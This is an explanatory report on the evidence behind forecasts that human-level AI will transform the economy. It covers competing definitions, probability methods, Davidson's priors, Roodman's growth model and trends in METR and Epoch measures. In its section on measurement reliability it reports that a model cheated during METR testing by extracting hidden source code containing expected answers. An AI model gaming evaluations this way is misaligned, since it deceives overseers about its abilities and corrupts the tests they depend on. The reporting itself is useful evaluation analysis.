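# The evidence behind forecasts that human-level AI and robots will transform the economy

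## What exactly is being forecast

Human-level AI is AI that can do human work about as well and as cheaply as people can. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by most accounts at Dartmouth College in 1956. Some researchers, company heads and forecasters now predict that it will arrive within years or a few decades, with capable robots arriving at the same time or soon after. They expect the economy to then change at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Others who follow the technology expect economic growth to stay close to its recent rate.

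This dispute is partly about facts and partly about words. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at or above human level across most non-physical work. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive offered a definition or a test. Even if both were right, that would not show what will happen to robots, wages or growth.

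### Five claims in a chain

The prediction joins five claims:

1. AI matches humans at mental work.
2. Robots match humans at physical work.
3. Both become cheap and reliable enough to use.
4. Firms and governments adopt them.
5. Growth, jobs or wages then change on a historic scale.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. For example, an AI system's ability to draft a good legal brief doesn't show whether a machine can wire a house. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gave cheap and capable robots only a 60% chance by 2043, even assuming that AGI algorithms had already been invented and were cheap to run.

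A model can also be capable without being useful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method (such as large language models) from the development of products (such as an AI code editor) and from diffusion, in which those products come into widespread productive use. On this view, tests of a model do not show whether the products built on it are any good.

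In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed a survey that separated AI's abilities from their use. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and counted an ability as achieved only if a system had it as cheaply and reliably as a human. They also warned respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting AI into existing work could still delay its use. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but the median economist, like the median respondent in every other group, expected the American economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast. A person can consistently accept the claims about AI's abilities while rejecting the claim about growth.

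AI can also be widely used without the expected effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. This is only one hospital, though, and its experience doesn't show what will happen to the profession once AI improves.

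### The main definitions

Published forecasts stop at different points along this chain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the largest surveys of AI researchers, uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The forecasts therefore take account of physical work and cost, but not of whether machines are adopted.

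An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. Respondents to the occupations question first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made full automation look harder. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or thought full automation meant that employers had actually automated. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the question's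 wording rules out that reading.

The abbreviation HLMI has other meanings. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, not including robots, and reports a median of 2030 among its forecasters. An older survey used it for AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser proposed one version that covers 95% of occupations, done as well as the median worker does them, at up to 10,000 times the human's cost. For a worker paid $25 an hour, that limit is $250,000 an hour, so a machine could meet this definition without replacing anyone. For someone interested in the job market, Muehlhauser suggested using 70% of occupations at human cost.

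Most definitions of AGI exclude physical work. LEAP, a standing panel of experts and forecasters, counts a commercially available system as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months.

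Transformative AI is a different sort of term, because it picks out AI by its effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version that AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
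- It can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016.
- It can drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

"Transformative" is a stronger word here than readers tend to assume. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, later explained that it meant a larger change in measures of human power and well-being than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars had produced. It also explained that the upheaval could come later than the date given for transformative AI. The full Industrial Revolution may already have been inevitable by 1810, although most of its effects came later, and AI could likewise make a transformation inevitable decades before it shows up in the statistics.

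*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives growth of 20% to 30% a year, so the two terms sometimes mean roughly the same thing.

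| Term | Source | Physical work | Cost condition | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Futures Project | No | None | No |
| AGI (LEAP) | Forecasting Research Institute | No | At most five times human cost | No, but the system must be on sale |
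| AGI | Davidson | No | No more than human cost | No |
| Transformative AGI | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Yes | Under $25 an hour | Yes, at scale |
| Transformative AI, short definition | Karnofsky | Not necessarily | None | Yes, through its effect |
| Explosive growth | Davidson | Not necessarily | None | Yes, through its effect |

### Two debaters who agree about AI

Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast both give human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by some date. In their conditional forecasts, which assume that it does arrive, the sceptic gives economic transformation a 10% chance and the enthusiast gives it 70%. The chance that human-level AI arrives by that date and transforms the economy is therefore 6% for the sceptic (0.60 × 0.10) and 42% for the enthusiast (0.60 × 0.70).

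Discussing test scores would not resolve these two people's disagreement. If new test results raised both their estimates that the machines will arrive from 60% to 90%, their forecasts of economic transformation would rise to 9% and 63%, further apart than before. Their crux, the question whose answer would change a conclusion, is what happens after the machines arrive. Experts disagree in much the same way. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among the experts they surveyed came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, with a smaller part coming from beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Even assuming rapid progress, those experts forecast American growth of only about 4% a year.

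"Transformation" therefore needs a threshold before anyone argues about it. Growth of 4% would delight a finance minister, and it is nowhere near 30%.

The sums above also leave out the possibility that the economy is transformed without human-level AI. If the sceptic gives this a 5% chance in the 40% of cases where human-level AI doesn't arrive, the total rises by two percentage points, to 8%. Karnofsky described such a case, in which AI speeds up science enormously but lacks many human abilities.

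### When multiplying steps misleads

The probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This rule is valid, so errors in forecasts that use it come from the probabilities people put in.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer the most thorough example. They estimated a 60% chance that the algorithms would be invented, 40% that someone would find a way to train AI faster than humans learn, 16% that running costs would fall below $25 an hour, 60% that robots would become cheap, and 46% that the supply of chips and power would grow enough. They also estimated a 70% to 95% chance of avoiding each of five setbacks: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%.

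Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns against this method with an example from politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. The original 2% may have been reasonable, since unlikely things do happen. But the estimates for the last two stages should have been higher, because a candidate who has survived four is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

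If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, all ten succeed 11% of the time. But the steps may all depend on whether the world is easy or hard. Say the two are equally likely, and each step independently succeeds 95% of the time in an easy world and 65% in a hard one. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but all ten now succeed 31% of the time. After nine have succeeded, the tenth has a 94% chance.

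The running-cost and chip-supply steps in the estimate for 2043 are linked in this way, because both depend on how much computation AGI needs. If AGI is cheap to run, it probably needs few chips, which makes it easier to build enough factories. The 46% for chips and power has to take that into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their figures are properly conditional, and some plainly are, because they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world does. They also note that conditioning can lower a probability, because governments that see AGI coming are more likely to regulate it or go to war over it.

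They invite doubters to substitute their own figures and predict that few will get above 10%. This is weaker support than it sounds because people avoid extreme probabilities, as Arbital observes. Multiplying the probabilities of enough steps will therefore bring almost any estimate close to zero, even when readers choose the figures themselves.

An estimate can also be too low because it ignores other routes to the outcome. This estimate's definition covers nearly all valuable work, so it requires robots, but transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense does not. Dropping that step raises the answer only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so the low total is due more to the figures for running costs and learning speed. The opposite mistake is also possible, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* indicates. Five independent routes at 10% each give a 41% chance that at least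 one succeeds, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is under 10%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. In the form that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

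Davidson arrived at a prior of about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, or odds of 8 to 92, before considering how AI has actually progressed. Suppose a set of test results had a 50% chance of appearing if AGI is coming by 2036 and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds become 40 to 92 and the probability rises to 40/132, or about 30%. Davidson considered priors from 1% to 18% plausible. The same evidence would raise those to about 5% and 52%, so two people who interpret the evidence the same way can still end up with very different probabilities.

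A high likelihood ratio does not always make a claim probable. The MIT course gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and an eye sign that is ten times as common among people who have it. After a doctor finds the sign, the odds are still only about 1 in 1,500. Impressive evidence can also have a low ratio. If everyone expected a record score whether or not AGI was near, the ratio is close to 1 and the score should not change anyone's estimate of whether AGI is near.

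Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent results with a ratio of 5 each would raise the probability from 8% to 68%. If the second test measures much the same skill as the first, the 30% reached after the first result already reflects most of the evidence the second provides.

The ratio also applies to only one claim. If the sceptic and the enthusiast both gave the machines an 8% chance of arriving, evidence about their arrival with a ratio of 5 would raise that to about 30%. The sceptic's probability of transformation would then rise from 0.8% to 3%, and the enthusiast's from 5.6% to 21%. Their probabilities of transformation if the machines arrive, 10% and 70%, would change only with evidence about adoption, jobs or growth.

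## How likely the forecast is before looking at AI progress

Many people find the forecast too wild to believe. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to quantify that reaction. He considered AI that could bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He estimated the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

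Karnofsky argued that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, nearly all founders fail to build the next Google. That record is the prior for any founder who expects to succeed, and the founder then has to explain what makes this company different. As comparison groups for his own forecast, Karnofsky considered all the centuries of human history, all the years people have spent trying to build AI, and the long record of economic growth. He also considered past AI hype, but thought it a poor reason to dismiss careful estimates. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose staff wrote the reports he relied on for AI research and economic growth.

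### The odds against a special century

Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%, because AI might soon replace humans as the main force in world events. The obvious objection is that there are many centuries and only one can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million.

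The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, developed a stricter version. He measured a period's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, instead of investing them for later. He concluded that the present is quite unlikely to be the most influential time ever. As part of his case, he calculated that if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion.

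Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that nobody knows how many people are to come, and that the prior should average over the possibilities. If the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential. A 10% chance of this is enough to make the prior at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. If N is the number of people in millions, the prior is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. The reply depends on the chance that extinction comes soon, so it has little force for someone who is confident of a long and prosperous future.

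Karnofsky replied that this is not an average century. If humans launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He acknowledged that this is still about a hundred times lower than his estimate. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180.

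The objection is much weaker against a purely economic forecast. People can accept that the Industrial Revolution transformed the economy without believing that it happened in the most important century of all time. They can therefore set this prior aside if they expect AI to matter as much as steam power did, but not if they expect it to determine the course of the next billion years.

### How long people have been trying

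Davidson asked what a person should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving only yearly updates on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

Laplace's rule of succession is an old way to estimate this kind of probability. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n+2) chance of success. Counting each year as an attempt, 64 years without AGI give a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

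Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, 1/m. In the simplest version of the method, the chance for the next year after n failed years is 1/(m+n). AGI fails to arrive within k more years only if every one of those years fails. The first fails with probability (m+n−1)/(m+n), the second with probability (m+n)/(m+n+1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (m+n−1)/(m+n+k−1). So:

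chance of AGI within k years = k / (m + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central choice was m = 300, which means expecting an even chance of success within the first 299 years. With n = 64 and k = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. With m = 100, it gives 8.9%, and both results match Davidson's report. By 2026 there had been 70 failed years, with 10 left until 2036, so n = 70 and k = 10. The chance is then 10/379, or 2.6%, with m = 300, and 10/179, or 5.6%, with m = 100.

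The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% is almost entirely due to the shorter window. A ten-year window starting in 2020 would have had a 2.7% chance, so six more years of failure made hardly any difference. Decades of failed attempts are therefore weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. With m = 300, seventy years of failure only lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. To get a much lower figure, you would have to assume from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

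The choice of m matters most, and Davidson based it on four reference classes. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance (1/m) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50; cautious estimate 1/300 | 0.3% to 7.8%; cautious estimate 2.6% |
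| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak but considered the first class the most informative. It rests on 11 scientific and technological successes that took a median of 75 years. A list of only successes makes success look too likely, so he lowered the cautious estimate. The second class limits how high the estimate can be, because if every such project had a high chance of succeeding in its first year, world-changing technologies would arrive all the time. The data on conjectures are the best, but proving a theorem may be little like building AGI.

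A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take. Someone who dislikes estimating the chance of success in the first year can instead estimate the chance within a century, which is 25% when m = 300.

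The assumption that every year has the same underlying chance of success is harder to accept, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must first solve several separate problems, which makes early success much less likely. If the chance of success within the first century stays the same, these versions raise the estimate for 2036, at most roughly doubling it.

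### Counting work instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because AI research has grown quickly. In a second version of the calculation, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. This accounts for diminishing returns, since a field's thousandth researcher-year counts for a tenth as much as its hundredth.

Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same estimate as it does when each trial is a calendar year. He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary years of progress. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 160, and the next 16 as 40. With m = 300, the formula gives 40/499, or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure. The estimate rises because the extra future trials raise it by more than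 the extra past failures, which lower it slightly.

A third version counts 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, while spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. This gave a chance of about 10%. The estimate rose to 15% mainly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date, since failures from the decades when nobody had computing power on the scale of the human brain are not very informative if AGI needs that much.

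Davidson's overall estimate combined the three versions with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. It put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical inputs gave 1% by 2036, and more aggressive ones gave 18%. Davidson also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

### Ten thousand years of economic growth

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and a jump to 30% would be a sharp break from that. Over a much longer period, though, growth has sped up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a main data series that starts in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019, when the total was $73.6 trillion. Davidson notes that annual growth in this data first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and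 3% shortly after 1900.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to this history. Without its random shocks and a term for depreciation, the model is:

growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. The median estimate for that date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

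Explosive growth would come slightly earlier. According to Davidson, the model's median for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky gave the result as 2043 to 2065, which omits the part of the range before the median.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect this acceleration. A larger population produces more ideas, and these raise output because any number of people can use an idea at once. For most of history, higher output then fed a larger population. Davidson cites a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that were isolated from one another. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. That fits the theory, but five regions are very few, and differences in their native plants and animals might explain part of the pattern.

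Infinite output is impossible. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman took his own date as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his model produced a collapse instead of a boom.

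The model also fits modern history badly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Since 1990, output has been well below what the model predicts. The output estimates for years before 1800 are also rough, because they are mostly estimates of population. Outside experts reviewed Davidson's two reports, but by the time of Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's.

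The main objection to the extrapolation is that growth in the richest countries has been steady for well over a century. Roodman notes that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The predicted acceleration should also have appeared by now. World growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and about 500 more to reach 3%. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that rate, growth would have reached 30% about 40 years later, before 1950.

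Davidson's explanation is that from about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output no longer led to more people and more ideas. On this account, growth could accelerate again if AI did the work those extra people would have done. But the two sides disagree about whether AI can do that, so Roodman's curve isn't independent evidence that it will. The curve does weaken the claim that growth never changes pace. Davidson would rely more on the steady trend for the near future and more on the long acceleration for later decades. Karnofsky said the steady trend made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

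### How much depends on the reference class

The prior depends heavily on when attempts to build AGI are assumed to have begun. If every year since 5000 BC, when people arguably started trying to automate their work, counts as a failed attempt, Davidson's method gives AGI only about a 0.2% chance by 2036, almost regardless of m. If the attempts began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and m is 50, the chance is 19%.

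How to count past transformations is just as open a question. Counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions gives two in 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years. Davidson also assumed two, but made the chance of a transformation in any year proportional to that year's technological progress, and got an upper limit of 1 in 130 for a modern year. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed counting people interested in AI timing instead of years. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them live during the last doubling before it, so a typical one should expect AGI soon.

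Some of these choices are better than others. A year when nobody was researching computers was not an attempt to build AGI in the way 2020 was. When Davidson weighted earlier years by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 220 modern years, and the estimate with m = 300 rose from 0.2% to 2.7%. The forum reader's class has the opposite problem, because people may become interested in AI timing for reasons that have little to do with how close AGI is. Without the extremes, the range is still as wide as Davidson's 1% to 18%, and the data behind it can't narrow it much further.

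In 2026 such a prior is mainly useful for working out how strong the other evidence has to be. To reach an even chance of AGI by 2036, that evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 37 if the prior is 2.6%, about 17 if it is 5.6%, and about 21 if it is Davidson's updated 4.6%. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems have achieved, so those achievements can still count towards the ratio. Growth in computing power can't count in full for someone who starts from the computing-power version, because that prior already includes it.

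## Trends in measured AI ability

Raising a prior of a few per cent to an even chance takes strong evidence, and measured AI progress is the obvious place to look for it. Much of the argument in late 2026 depends on three measures. METR's time horizon tracks the length of the software tasks that a model can finish. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for useful tasks. All three have improved quickly, and the improvement in each has sped up at some point since 2024.

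### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR would expect a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may need far less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

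The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.
2. METR gives the AI model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
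3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4, so if h is two hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The 99% horizon is just over one minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

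The time a task takes a human expert is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 16 hours to a month

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the 50% horizon is 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 from 2023, about two hours for OpenAI's o3, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and about 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023, and every 88.6 days since 2024.

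Forecasters usually extrapolate from these figures by picking a task length that matters and counting the doublings needed to reach it. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a model reached 16 hours on 8 May 2026.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
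| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | About 665 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | About 440 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | About 300 days | March 2027 |

The first and last dates are a year apart, although all three come from the same data. The date in the middle row is itself uncertain, because METR's 95% interval for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days.

A model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, would still fail half of the month-long tasks in METR's set. If its curve were as steep as the one in the example above, its 80% horizon would be about 42 hours and would have to double twice more to reach a month. METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been much alike. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the trend at those higher rates.

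The model also would not be able to do a month of an experienced employee's work. METR's human testers start with no knowledge of the project, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

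### How reliable the measurements are

The recent figures are the least certain, because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. When a model solves nearly every task, the point where its success rate falls to 50% depends on a few long ones. On 8 May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and that is where the extrapolation above begins.

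Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

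METR called none of the three robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that on standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did conclude that the model was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this partly on the long-term trend, so the conclusion can't be used to test whether that trend is continuing.

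The choice of tasks affects the trend too. Switching from the old task set to the new one shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. This was mainly because estimates for old models fell (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and estimates for recent ones rose (by 55% for GPT-5). METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but it considers the new set better.

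Another limitation is that nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, which AI companies have worked especially hard to automate. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and that it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

If METR is right that trends are similar across fields, a field where the time horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of 2.4 years at the rate since 2023, or 3.6 years at the slower rate. The narrow range of tasks tested would then be a reason to expect the forecast to come true later, but not to reject it. However, this assumes that the trend holds in fields where success is hard to check automatically, which are also the hardest to measure.

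The main finding holds despite these weaknesses. In under three years, the horizon of the best models grew from a few minutes to several hours, and no plausible correction for human baselines or task choice would make that ninetyfold increase small. But the weaknesses do undermine any forecast that depends on the exact doubling time or on measurements since the spring of 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

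The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it less sensitive to the quirks of any one test. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Had the best score risen from 137 in September 2024 by 14 points a year, it would have reached about 167 by then, so the new model is roughly half a year ahead of the trend. The best score in June was 162, and a gain of 12 points in five months is about twice the earlier pace. But Epoch's 90%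 interval for the June model was more than six points wide, and two scores are too few to establish a new trend.

Unlike the time horizon, the index uses points that have no meaning outside its own scale. At 14 points a year, the best model would reach 200 in the autumn of 2028, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do, or what score would correspond to human-level AI. The index is good for comparing models and noticing changes of pace, but using it to forecast a date for AGI requires assuming what score AGI would have.

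Epoch AI's analysis offers some support for the acceleration in METR's data. It dates a 90% speed-up in Epoch AI's own index to April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in the time horizon to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems. Three of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined had accelerated. The exception was based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

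If that explanation is right, the speed-up partly reflects what companies chose to train for. The index and the time horizon are then not independent evidence of an acceleration, because a single change in training methods probably made both rise faster.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.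 A loss of 0.99 means that this probability was typically about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was typically about 47%.

Companies rarely publish their models' loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) because he wanted developers to agree on shared safety limits based on loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

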